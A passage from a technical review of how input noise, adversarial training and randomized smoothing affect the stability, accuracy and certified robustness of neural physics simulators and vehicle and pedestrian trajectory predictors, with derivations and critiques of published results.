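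In practice, a network can't remove all of the error, because it receives only the sum $x+\delta$. Training with squared error makes it output the average target of all examples whose inputs look alike. It can therefore correct only the part of the error that can be inferred from its input. For example, a particle that moves differently from all its neighbours may have an error in its input.

Developers face the same choice with predictors that output the whole future at once, if the target's last measured position is the origin. When noise moves that position by half a metre, the developer has to measure the true future from the moved origin. If the developer instead copies the future coordinates from the clean example, the network learns to forecast a path parallel to the true one and half a metre away. With noise in the heading, the same mistake rotates the forecast by the full heading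 error.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop showed in 1995 that training with a little input noise is approximately the same as training without noise and adding a penalty, a result that *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) restates. Suppose that training adds fresh Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input $x$ and keeps the true next state $y$ as the target. Let $J$ be the matrix of first derivatives of the predictor $f$, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Expanding $f(x+\varepsilon)$ to second order and averaging over the noise gives

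$$\mathbb E\lVert f(x+\varepsilon)-y\rVert^2\approx\lVert f(x)-y\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert J(x)\rVert^2+\sigma^2\sum_k\big(f_k(x)-y_k\big)\nabla^2f_k(x).$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary error, and the second is the penalty, where $\lVert J\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. The terms that contain $\varepsilon$ only once disappear because the noise averages to zero.

The last term, which contains second derivatives, averages to zero if $f(x)$ equals the mean of the outcomes $y$ that follow $x$, which is the goal of training with squared error. The penalty moves $f$ away from that mean by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$, so what remains of the last term is proportional to $\sigma^4$. This argument holds at the end of successful training. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) studies noise added to a network's weights,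 where the same argument is used to drop a similar term, and reports that this term harms training.

The penalty explains why noise stabilises rollouts. For small errors, $\lVert J\rVert$ is an upper limit on the multiplier $L$ in the error recursion, so a smaller $\lVert J\rVert$ means slower error growth. But the penalty works only on average and only near the training data, so noise injection cannot guarantee stability. *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) therefore overstates the effect when it says that adding Gaussian noise to its inputs serves to "guarantee stable rollouts".

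The penalty also depends on the choice of target. If a predictor outputs a displacement $g(x)$, its next state is $x+g(x)$ and the matrix of derivatives for the whole step is $I+J_g$. Corrected targets penalise $\lVert I+J_g\rVert^2$, which pulls the error multiplier towards 0, where a step erases every error. Uncorrected targets penalise $\lVert J_g\rVert^2$, which pulls the multiplier towards 1, where a step carries every error forward unchanged.

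### Directions missing from the data

*On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (Floryan, 2024) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly. The true system is linear, so each state is a fixed matrix times the previous one. The predictor is a single layer of weights trained to learn this matrix. Training starts from random weights and reduces the squared error by gradient descent.

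The analysis splits the state into perpendicular directions according to how much the recorded data vary along each. Let $s_i^2$ be the mean squared size of the data along direction $i$, $n$ the number of variables in the state and $\tau$ the training time. The gap between the learned and the true behaviour then shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-s_i^2\tau/n}.$$

Training is faster where the data are larger. Where the data are zero, the weights keep their random initial values.

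Those values can make a rollout unstable. For example, recordings of a cart on a straight rail contain no sideways movement. If the initial weights multiply a sideways error by 1.1 at each step, training on these recordings does not change this, and one-step tests on them do not reveal it. In a rollout, a sideways error of 0.001 grows to 0.117 in 50 steps. Floryan finds that common ways of choosing the initial weights can produce such growth. The risk is higher for predictors that learn a rate of change, because each of their initial growth rates has an even chance of being positive.

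The stability of the real system often causes this gap in the data. Friction or control quickly removes any departure from normal motion, so recordings contain few examples of departures, which the predictor would need in order to learn to be stable.

Noise supplies training examples in every direction, including those the original data leave empty. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the initial weights along an empty direction decay in proportion to $e^{-\sigma^2\tau/n}$, and the learned multiplier goes to zero, training the network to discard any input along that direction as noise. If $\sigma$ is ten times smaller, the same decay takes 100 times as much training.

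With uncorrected targets, a predictor that outputs displacements would learn to output zero along an empty direction, which gives a multiplier of 1. Errors there would no longer grow by themselves, but they would never shrink, and new errors would keep adding to them.

### How noise shrinks real motion

Noise also changes the directions that do contain data. Suppose that the true system multiplies a quantity by $a$ at each step and the predictor multiplies it by $w$. The data have mean squared size $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error in training is

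$$(w-a)^2s^2+w^2\sigma^2.$$

This is the ordinary error plus the sensitivity penalty, and it is exact here because a linear predictor has no second derivatives. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w=a\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}=a\,\frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}},$$

where the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is $s^2/\sigma^2$. Floryan obtains the same factor for each direction of the full system. It is always below 1, so the predictor underestimates the true motion. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) finds a related effect in the model it analyses, where Gaussian noise acts partly as a weighted ridge penalty, a penalty on large weights.

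The loss looks negligible in one step but compounds in a rollout. The table shows a quantity whose true factor is 0.95.

| Noise as a share of the signal | SNR | Learned factor | Signal lost after 50 steps, compared with the true system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9499 | 0.5% |
| 3.2% | 1,000 | 0.9491 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.9406 | 39% |
| 32% | 10 | 0.8636 | 99% |

With an SNR of 100, the true signal falls to 7.7% of its initial size after 50 steps, while the predicted signal falls to 4.7%, which is 39% too small. This percentage does not depend on the true factor. At the same SNR, a frictionless pendulum would appear to lose 39% of its swing in 50 steps, as if it had friction.

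Uncorrected targets cause much less distortion here because they shrink only the displacement, which is −5% of the current value per step. The learned factor is therefore 0.9505, and the predicted signal is about 2.6% too large after 50 steps. Uncorrected targets thus introduce less bias where there are data, but they are weaker in regions without data.

Shorter steps increase the loss of signal because covering the same time takes more of them. If 50 steps of 0.1 seconds become 500 steps of 0.01 seconds and the SNR stays at 100, less than 1% of the true signal remains after five seconds. In Floryan's analysis of predictors that learn a rate of change, this loss appears as an extra bias that grows as the time step shrinks.

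Equal noise in all directions harms small movements most. Suppose the noise in a car's velocity is 0.5 m/s, and its speed varies by 5 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s sideways. The SNR is 100 for forward movement but only 1 for sideways movement, so a linear predictor would halve the sideways speed at every step and erase lane changes. A network that reads several past states can average out some of the noise and would lose less, at least if the errors are independent.

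Floryan suggests adding noise only along directions in which the data don't vary, so that it doesn't shrink real motion. Other remedies are to confine the predictor to the directions found in the data, or to start from weights that are guaranteed to be stable.

Limiting noise to the middle of training may also help. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) uses no noise for the first 10% of training, adds a little until 80%, and then turns it off. In the linear case, this schedule should keep most of the benefit without the bias, because the final clean phase corrects the shrinkage in directions with data but preserves the damping in directions without data. Directions with little data would recover slowly. In a deep network, all directions share weights, so the clean phase could also undo some of the damping.

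This does not prove what happens in a nonlinear network, but Floryan argues that damping is general enough to carry over, and notes that experiments on nonlinear systems have found the same trade-off between stability and bias.

### When shrinkage is the right answer

The shrunken factor is a bias on clean inputs, but it can be the best choice when the deployed predictor's inputs contain the same noise. Suppose that the predictor receives $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ has the same variance as the training noise. Multiplying by the true factor $a$ passes on the whole measurement error, so the mean squared error is $a^2\sigma^2$. Multiplying by the shrunken factor reduces it to

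$$a^2\sigma^2\,\frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}.$$

Shrinking the factor halves the error when the SNR is 1, because half of the variation in the measurements is noise and a large measurement probably contains a large error. When the SNR is 100, it reduces the error by only 1%. On clean inputs, the shrunken factor introduces an error that the true factor doesn't have.

This argument applies to one forecast from one noisy measurement. In a rollout, only the first step uses a measurement, so the best forecast for step 50 shrinks the measured value once, by about 1% at an SNR of 100. A one-step predictor trained with noise shrinks the value at every step, which reduces it by 39% after 50 steps. Training noise at the right level for the sensor can therefore be far too strong for a rollout.

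A predictor that outputs the whole future at once applies the shrinkage from noise training only once, so training it on realistic sensor noise is less risky. A developer who needs a rollout could instead filter the measurements first and add only as much training noise as stability requires.

### The DeformingBeam test

Bazzi, Cardinaux and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates* (2026), using a network that simulates deforming solids. They trained it on DeformingBeam, a set of simulated beams, with four levels of Gaussian noise. Errors are root-mean-square values on validation data.

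| Noise level | Rollout error | One-step error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.000278 |
| 0.0002 | 0.286 | 0.000330 |
| 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.000427 |
| 0.02 | 0.199 | 0.000700 |

Noise of 0.002 cut the rollout error by 79% and raised the one-step error by 54%. Noise ten times smaller or larger gave no improvement over training without noise. One-step error rose with every increase in noise, so a developer who tuned the noise by one-step error would choose none and get nearly five times the rollout error of a model trained with noise of 0.002.

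Bazzi and colleagues do not report how much the results of this test varied between training runs. In their other experiments, the standard deviation between repeated runs was often between 15% and 40% of the average rollout error. A fivefold improvement is probably too large to be due to chance, but the apparent harm from the smallest noise level could be due to chance. They also chose the best noise level using the same validation data that the table reports, which may make that level look slightly better than it is.

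The pattern fits Floryan's analysis, in which weak noise acts too slowly and strong noise shrinks real motion. Bazzi and colleagues measured neither effect, so the pattern doesn't confirm that these were the causes. The noise levels they tested were a factor of ten apart, so the results also don't show how precisely a developer has to set the noise, and the best level might be 0.001 or 0.005.

### Choosing the noise level

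The most direct way to choose a noise level is to train at several levels and compare rollouts on held-out data, but each level needs a new training run. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) compares noise with a direct penalty on sensitivity for reservoir computers, networks in which only the output weights are trained. Changing the strength of the penalty only rescales a known matrix, whereas changing the noise level requires computing the network's responses again, so tuning the penalty usually takes less computation.

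Developers can also derive the noise level from the data. Choi and Macedo (2026), in *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength*, trained two networks to simulate collapsing dams and slopes. They based the noise on how much velocities varied in each training set, which gave 0.067 m/s for large slopes and 0.020 m/s for small ones. This adapts the noise to the scale of the motion and controls the shrinkage, but it does not account for the size of the network's own errors, which the noise is meant to imitate.

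A third approach is to measure the errors and base the noise on them. *FeelWorld* (2026), a model that predicts what a robot will see and feel, sets its noise to approximate the prediction errors that occur in rollouts, and also trains on rollouts. *VSpark* (2026) applies the idea to robot actions instead of forecasts. It compares the actions of a small network with those of the larger network it is meant to imitate, and draws noise with the same covariance as the differences. The noise is therefore larger in joints where the errors are larger, and correlated between joints whose errors are correlated.

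Noise matched to the measured one-step error is probably too small. In the DeformingBeam test, the best noise was about seven times the one-step error of the network trained without noise, if both are in the same units. For goop, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues' network had a one-step error of 0.000054, and the noise in the latest velocity was 12 times as large. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that noise should match the error a rollout has accumulated after several steps, which is also the error the predictor has to correct.

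### Noise of the wrong size

For a single forecast, training noise that only roughly matches the deployed sensor's noise still gives most of the benefit. For the linear predictor with $a=1$ and $s=1$, and sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1, training without noise gives a mean squared error of 1, and training with the correct noise gives 0.5. Training with a noise standard deviation of either 0.5 or 2 gives 0.68, which achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in error.

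Too much training noise does more harm when the sensor is accurate. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, training with the correct noise barely reduces the error, from 0.0100 to 0.0099, while training with noise of 0.5 raises it to 0.046.

### Noise with the wrong pattern over time

A network trained with noise of the right size can still learn the wrong correction, because averaging does not remove errors that persist from frame to frame. Suppose a network trains on stationary objects, with independent errors of 0.1 metres in each of 11 positions. It learns to average the positions, and if it also outputs an uncertainty estimate, it learns to output about 0.03 metres. If the real error is a constant offset of 0.1 metres, the forecast is off by the full 0.1 metres, but the uncertainty estimate is still 0.03 metres.

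In the opposite mismatch, a network trained on errors that barely change over the history learns that averaging helps little, so it wastes information by failing to smooth out independent jitter in its input. These effects may explain part of the advantage that Da Silva Martins and colleagues found for correlated noise on real tracker output.

In a rollout, a predictor's errors usually build up smoothly. Training with independent noise teaches a network to treat only jerky movement as error, so it will tend to mistake its own smooth drift for real motion. Random-walk noise is closer to this drift. In the scheme of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, the errors in the last two velocities have a correlation of 0.89.

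Parthipan, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators*, used noise as a substitute for rollouts. They took the recorded state at step $t$ and added noise whose variance grew with $t$, so they didn't have to run the predictor for $t$ steps to train it on the states it would reach. They had to tune the noise separately for each system. On Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, a plain random walk gave too little noise at early steps, so they set the variance to $0.0042+0.000014\,t$ on data scaled to a variance of 1. The constant term is larger than the growing term for the first 300 steps, so for most of that time the noise hardly resembled a random walk.

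On Lorenz 96, adding noise alone hardly changed the error of the average forecast, but it brought the spread of the forecasts closer to their actual error, which made the predictor's uncertainty more reliable. Parthipan and colleagues suspect that reducing the noise during training would work better, because the predictor's errors shrink as it improves, but they did not test this.

Gaussian noise drawn separately for each object also lacks the spatial pattern of real errors. If a simulator makes a pile of sand slide too fast, thousands of neighbouring grains are wrong in the same direction. Their relative positions look normal, so nothing in the input reveals the error. *TRACE* (2026), a simulator of granular materials, gives this as the reason input noise solves only part of the problem, and therefore follows one-step training with training on rollouts.

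## Worst-case perturbations, adversarial training and guarantees

Training with random noise prepares a predictor for typical input errors. Worst-case tests instead search for an adversarial perturbation, the change $\delta$ that maximises the forecast error $L(f(X+\delta),Y)$ within a set $S$ of allowed changes to the history. The result depends heavily on $S$. If $S$ allowed any change, the search could replace the car's history with that of a car driving the other way, and the resulting error would not measure robustness.

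### Which changes to allow

The simplest way to limit a perturbation is to cap its size. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) let each past position move by up to 0.5 or 1 metre along each axis. They chose 1 metre as the furthest a standard car can shift without entering another lane.

Limiting only the size of a perturbation permits motion that no vehicle can produce. If positions arrive every 0.1 seconds, moving one position 0.5 metres to the left and the next 0.5 metres to the right adds a sideways speed of 10 m/s. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by altering the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, and computing the positions from a model of its motion. An attack can also keep speeds and accelerations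 within the range of recorded traffic, so the altered history resembles normal driving.

These extra limits greatly reduce the error an attack adds. Cao and colleagues trained the predictor AgentFormer on nuScenes. On clean data, the best of its five forecasts had an ADE of 1.86 metres. Their attack raised this to 8.57 metres with the 1-metre limit. An older attack with the same limit and more constraints raised it to only 3.34 metres, adding 78% less error. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the older attack's extra constraints, though the two attacks may also differ in how well they search.

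The limits must also suit the cause of the change. A measurement error leaves the recorded future correct, but Cao and colleagues imagine a hostile driver who actually follows the altered path, so the recorded future may be wrong. For example, a car that drifts left at 1 m/s will probably end up further left, yet the test counts that forecast as an error. Schumann and colleagues point out that earlier attacks often used a recorded future that the vehicle might not be able to reach from its altered past. Their attack adds constraints to keep that future reachable.

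### How an attack searches

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent. The attack starts from the true history and computes how the forecast error changes with each past position. It then moves the positions a small step in the direction that increases the error, and returns any position that breaks a limit to the nearest allowed value. Cao and colleagues repeated this 20 times, after which further steps added little.

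The search requires access to the network's weights. But Schumann and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations computed for one predictor often work on others trained on similar data. The error an attack causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a better search might find a more harmful change.

Early tests found this weakness in several predictor designs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022) attacked FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on the ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes datasets and increased forecast error by more than 150%. Zheng, Ying and colleagues (*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, 2023) altered the map instead of the history. This increased error on nuScenes for predictors that take the map as an image and for those that take it as a set of connected points.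 These predictors are now several years old, so the size of the error increases is a poor guide to current systems.

### What a worst case says about ordinary noise

A small worst-case error guarantees a small error under any noise within the same limits, but a large worst-case error is much weaker evidence of how a predictor handles ordinary noise.

The gap is easy to calculate for a forecast that is a weighted sum of measured positions. If each position may move by up to $\varepsilon$ along an axis, the worst perturbation moves every position by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which shifts the forecast by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The next table gives this shift at $\varepsilon=0.1$ metres for the two eight-second forecasts from 11 positions calculated earlier, and compares it with the effect of random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres.

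| Forecast | Random errors, standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity from the last two positions | 11.4 m | 16.1 m |
| Line fitted to all 11 positions | 0.81 m | 2.3 m |

The worst-case error is 1.4 times the typical random error for the first forecast and 2.9 times for the second, where more of the random errors cancel. For a weighted sum of $n$ positions, this ratio can't exceed $\sqrt n$.

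A neural network has no such limit, since it can react sharply to one rare pattern. In Jost and colleagues' nuScenes tests, random noise changed the average error of two predictors by at most about 2%, while Cao and colleagues' 0.5-metre attack increased AgentFormer's error by 174%. The models and noise sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why attack results can't replace a test with realistic sensor noise.

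### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training applies the attack during training. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y\big)\Big].$$

At each training step, the inner maximisation finds a harmful perturbation for the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed history. If $S$ limits the total length of $\delta$ to a small $\varepsilon$, the inner maximum is approximately $L+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_X L\rVert$. Training therefore penalises sensitivity in the most harmful direction, whereas noise injection penalises sensitivity averaged over all directions.

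Standard adversarial training worked poorly on AgentFormer. With perturbations limited to 0.5 metres, it reduced the ADE under attack from 5.09 to 3.81 metres but raised the ADE on clean data by 35%, from 1.86 to 2.52 metres. Cao and colleagues developed RobustTraj, a three-part method, to reduce this loss of accuracy on clean data.

The first part strengthens the attack used in training. AgentFormer draws a random code for each forecast and turns it into a path, so the gradient that guides the attack depends on the draw. RobustTraj replaces the random code with the mean of its distribution while it searches for a perturbation, so the same history always produces the same gradient.

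The second part trains on clean and perturbed histories together. If $c(X)$ is the network's internal encoding of the history, the training loss is

$$L(X+\delta,Y)+L(X,Y)+\beta\,\lVert c(X+\delta)-c(X)\rVert,$$

with $\beta=0.1$. The clean term keeps the network accurate on ordinary input. The last term keeps the encoding of a perturbed history close to that of the original, because a very noisy encoding can lead the network to ignore the history altogether.

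The third part adds new training scenes, using a simple model of a car's steering and acceleration to produce altered paths that a real car could drive. The method pushes each vehicle forwards, backwards, left or right, while discouraging collisions and keeping the vehicle in its lane.

Cao and colleagues measured each part on a smaller AgentFormer without map input. The table shows ADE in metres, with a 1-metre limit on the attack.

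| Training | Clean data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Deterministic gradient path | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Also similar encodings | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| Also the clean loss | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| Also feasible new scenes | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Most of the robustness comes from the deterministic path, which suggests that standard adversarial training failed mainly because its attacks were weak. Adding the new scenes barely changed the error under attack but recovered some accuracy on clean data.

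### What the 46% and the 3% mean

Cao and colleagues report that RobustTraj improves performance by 46% on adversarial data at a cost of 3% on clean data. Both figures are changes in ADE for the full AgentFormer on nuScenes, with a 0.5-metre limit:

$$\frac{5.09-2.73}{5.09}=46\%,\qquad\frac{1.91-1.86}{1.86}\approx3\%.$$

The first figure compares errors under attack and the second compares errors on clean data, so they have different denominators. After the improvement, an attack still raises the error by 43%, from 1.91 to 2.73 metres. Under the older, more constrained attack, RobustTraj reduced the error by only 18%, from 2.62 to 2.14 metres.

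The loss of 0.05 metres affects every clean forecast, while the gain of 2.36 metres affects only attacked ones, so average error falls only if more than about 2% of histories contain perturbations this harmful. For the more constrained attack, the share must exceed 9%. Deliberate attacks are surely much rarer than that. The case for RobustTraj therefore depends on large errors being far more dangerous than small ones, or on the method also helping with ordinary noise, which these tests didn't measure.

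Cao and colleagues provide some evidence that attacks on a predictor can cause collisions. They connected AgentFormer to a program that plans the self-driving car's path and attacked several frames in a row. The original predictor led to ten collisions, and RobustTraj avoided all ten. They do not report how many scenes they tried, so the collision rate is unknown.

Training also takes more computation. Each RobustTraj training step makes roughly four passes through the network instead of one, with two for the attack, one on the perturbed history and one on the clean history, though the trained predictor runs as fast as before. The result holds only for the attacks tested, and a stronger attack might still cause large errors.

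### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes an existing predictor less sensitive to input perturbations without retraining it. The system adds independent Gaussian noise to several copies of the history, forecasts from each copy, and returns the mean or median forecast. A perturbation that works only at one exact history loses much of its effect because the noise moves most copies away from that history.

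Schumann and colleagues averaged the forecasts of two vehicle predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, over 20 noisy copies of the input. They used L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which a car turns left across oncoming traffic, and rounD, a dataset of drone recordings of German roundabouts. They added noise either to the positions or to the control inputs, scaling the control noise to produce similar position errors. The table shows results for noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. Each cell gives the ADE in metres, first on clean data and then under an attack with a 1-metre limit.

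| Predictor and data | No smoothing | Position noise | Control noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 / 2.06 | 0.47 / 2.02 | 0.64 / 2.56 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 / 2.95 | 1.42 / 2.72 | 1.16 / 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 / 6.34 | 0.34 / 2.71 | 0.53 / 4.88 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 / 0.75 | 1.50 / 1.64 | 0.49 / 0.57 |

For each predictor, one type of noise reduced the error under attack on both datasets, but that type differed between predictors. Position noise reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack, though by only 2% on L-GAP, but more than doubled ADAPT's on rounD. A developer therefore has to test the types of noise on each predictor.

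The results for Trajectron++ on rounD contradict the statement in the paper's abstract that the improvement comes without a loss of accuracy on unattacked data. The model's clean error rose from 0.116 to 0.341 metres, and was still 0.300 metres in the best version, which also trained on noisy histories. Training on control noise gave a better compromise in this case, with errors of 0.376 metres on clean data and 1.10 metres under attack.

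It is unclear from the description whether Schumann and colleagues recomputed the attack for each smoothed predictor. If they did not, the results overstate the protection, because an attacker who knows about the smoothing can search for a change that worsens the averaged forecast. The study also measures error only for particular attacks, so it gives no guarantee. Smoothing requires 20 forecasts instead of one.

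### A limit that holds for every perturbation

Smoothing can also give an upper limit on how far any perturbation of a given length can move the forecast. Let $f$ be one coordinate of a forecast, with values that always lie between $l$ and $u$. Let $\tilde f(X)$ be its mean over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let

$$p=\frac{\tilde f(X)-l}{u-l}$$

be the position of that mean within the range. The question is how much the mean can change when the history moves by a vector of length $R$.

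Consider every function with values between $l$ and $u$ that has the observed mean. Moving the history makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and those furthest in the direction of the move gain most. The mean therefore rises most if $f$ equals $u$ beyond some threshold in that direction and $l$ everywhere else. To match the observed mean, a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies must lie beyond the threshold. Along any one direction the noise is an ordinary Gaussian number, so the threshold is at $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. After the move, the fraction beyond the threshold is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+R/\sigma)$. The same argument in the opposite direction gives the lower limit, so

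$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac R\sigma\Big)\;\le\;\tilde f(X+\delta)\;\le\;l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac R\sigma\Big)$$

for every $\delta$ no longer than $R$. The noise in the smoothing is Gaussian, but the limit holds for any kind of perturbation.

This limit can be very loose. Suppose $f$ is a pedestrian's sideways position 4.8 seconds ahead, with values between −10 and 10 metres and a mean of 0, so that $p=0.5$. With $R=\sigma=0.1$ metres, the formula gives

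$$-10+20\,\Phi(\pm1)\approx\pm6.8\text{ m}.$$

The formula guarantees only that a 10-centimetre change in the input will not move the forecast by more than 6.8 metres. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.4 metres tightens this limit to 2.0 metres, but the added noise may make the forecasts less accurate. Both limits would be the same even if every noisy copy gave a forecast within a centimetre of 0, because the formula uses only the mean and the range.

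The median avoids this problem. The same argument, applied to the event that a forecast falls below some value, shows that the median after the move lies between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ quantiles of the forecasts before it. With $R=\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If all forecasts lie within a centimetre of 0, the limits do too. If the forecast is a weighted sum of positions, the limits are $R\lVert w\rVert$ on either side of it, which is exactly the worst case.

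### Certified forecasts for pedestrians

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, applied both the mean and median versions to pedestrians, predicting 12 future positions from nine past ones. For the mean, they set a range from the smallest and largest forecasts on the training data and clipped later forecasts to that range. The median needs no range and gave considerably tighter limits in their tests.

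They certified a radius of $R=0.1$ metres, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes over the whole history. Spread evenly over nine positions, this allows a shift of only 3.3 centimetres each. Random noise of about 2.4 centimetres in every coordinate typically produces a change of the same total size. The certificate therefore does not cover errors like the 0.66 metres in the robot recordings of EgoTraj-Bench.

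The next table gives results from the 2024 version of the paper for three pedestrian predictors. The guaranteed FDE is the distance from the true endpoint to the furthest point within the certified limits. The guaranteed collision figure is the share of cases in which another person is within those limits. FDE is in metres.

| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Guaranteed FDE | Collisions, smoothed | Collisions, guaranteed |
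|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy by 2% to 8%. The certified limits were so wide that they could not rule out a collision in about half the cases. Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate predictor is not always the most robust, since EqMotion had the lowest FDE but the highest guaranteed FDE. This evidence is weak, because the three guaranteed values differ by only 7 centimetres and D-Pool lost more accuracy in reaching its lower value.

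Adding more smoothing noise tightens the limits but makes forecasts less accurate. Removing noise from each copy before forecasting improves this trade-off. For EqMotion with an FDE of 1.2 metres, a simple filter reduced the half-width of the certified region, measured along its diagonal, from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. The 2025 version of the paper replaces the filter with a small neural network trained to remove noise in steps.

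These limits cover errors in one person's history. When Bahari and colleagues added noise to everyone in the scene, the half-width grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same accuracy. The guarantee is also approximate, because the formula requires exact quantiles and the published algorithm estimates them from 100 noisy copies without correcting for sampling error.

A supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* compares the guaranteed error of a smoothed EqMotion with the error of the original under attack. A perturbation of length 0.1 metres raised the original's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, while the smoothed version's FDE was guaranteed not to exceed 1.87 metres. The original's true worst case is therefore at least 1.73 metres and the smoothed version's is at most 1.87, so the comparison doesn't show which is lower.

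Bahari and colleagues processed 100 copies in less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, which is fast enough for use in a moving vehicle if few people are in view.

### Certificates over several forecasts

When a predictor returns several forecasts, Bahari and colleagues certify each one separately and report the one with the lowest guaranteed FDE. With 20 forecasts from EqMotion, the 2024 version reports an FDE of 0.39 metres and a half-width of 0.51, compared with 1.13 and 0.99 for a single forecast. Choosing the best of the 20 requires knowing the true trajectory, so a planner in traffic can't use these narrower limits without another way to identify that forecast.

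Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify a different property, namely whether a forecast stays within a safety threshold $s$ of the true path. In the first version, a noisy copy counts as safe if the best of its 20 forecasts has an ADE of at most $s$. If a fraction $p$ of the copies is safe, the earlier argument shows that a change of length $R$ can lower this to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$. At least half of the copies therefore remain safe up to the radius

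$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.4$ metres and 95% of copies safe, the certified radius is 0.66 metres. The method replaces $p$ with a cautious estimate that allows for sampling error. Even if all 10,000 copies are safe, the estimate stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about $3.2\,\sigma$. The radius covers the combined change to everyone's history, so if four people's histories change equally, each may change by at most half the radius.

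The certificate guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies would still produce at least one acceptable forecast among 20. Like other best-of-several scores, it ignores the probabilities assigned to the forecasts, so it would still hold if a perturbation made the acceptable forecast very unlikely and the planner acted on a wrong one. Computing it requires the true future, so it can be used to evaluate a predictor on recordings but not to give warnings in traffic.

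The second version covers "all possible predictions", but by default the algorithm uses a weaker condition and counts a noisy copy as safe if, with high statistical confidence, at least 99% of its forecasts lie within the threshold. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested this on selected trajectories. For one pedestrian in the hotel scene, with $\sigma=0.3$ metres, the certified radii in metres were as follows.

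| Smoothed predictor | $s=2$ m | $s=3$ m | $s=4$ m | $s=5$ m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

With this noise level and number of samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.73 metres. The larger thresholds are too loose to be very informative. If a person walks at 1.3 m/s for 4.8 seconds, a forecast that they stand still has an ADE of about 3.4 metres, so it would count as safe at a threshold of 4 or 5 metres. Predictors designed to return varied forecasts are hard to certify at small thresholds, because some of their forecasts are meant to differ from what the person did.

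Smoothing had mixed effects on accuracy in tests on 500 samples from the standard pedestrian scenes and a set of drone videos. In the pedestrian scenes, Trajectron++ had an ADE of 0.29 metres without smoothing and between 0.26 and 0.28 with it, even with noise of 1 metre. MemoNet's ADE rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres with noise of 1 metre. AgentFormer's fell from 0.28 to 0.14 metres with noise of 0.1 metres, but the scoring may explain part of this drop. The method groups the forecasts from all copies into 20 clusters and scores the cluster centre closest to the true path. Twenty well-spread centres cover more possible paths than 20 random forecasts, so the best one can be closer to the true path even if the predictor is no better.

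This method needs far more computation than that of Bahari and colleagues. The first version needs 10,000 noisy copies with 20 forecasts each, or 200,000 forecasts per input, and the second uses a million. Zhang, Jin and colleagues give no running times, but they limited the first test to 500 samples because of the time sampling takes. If 100 copies take 0.1 seconds, an upper estimate from EqMotion, 10,000 would take ten seconds, about twice the 4.8 seconds the forecast covers.

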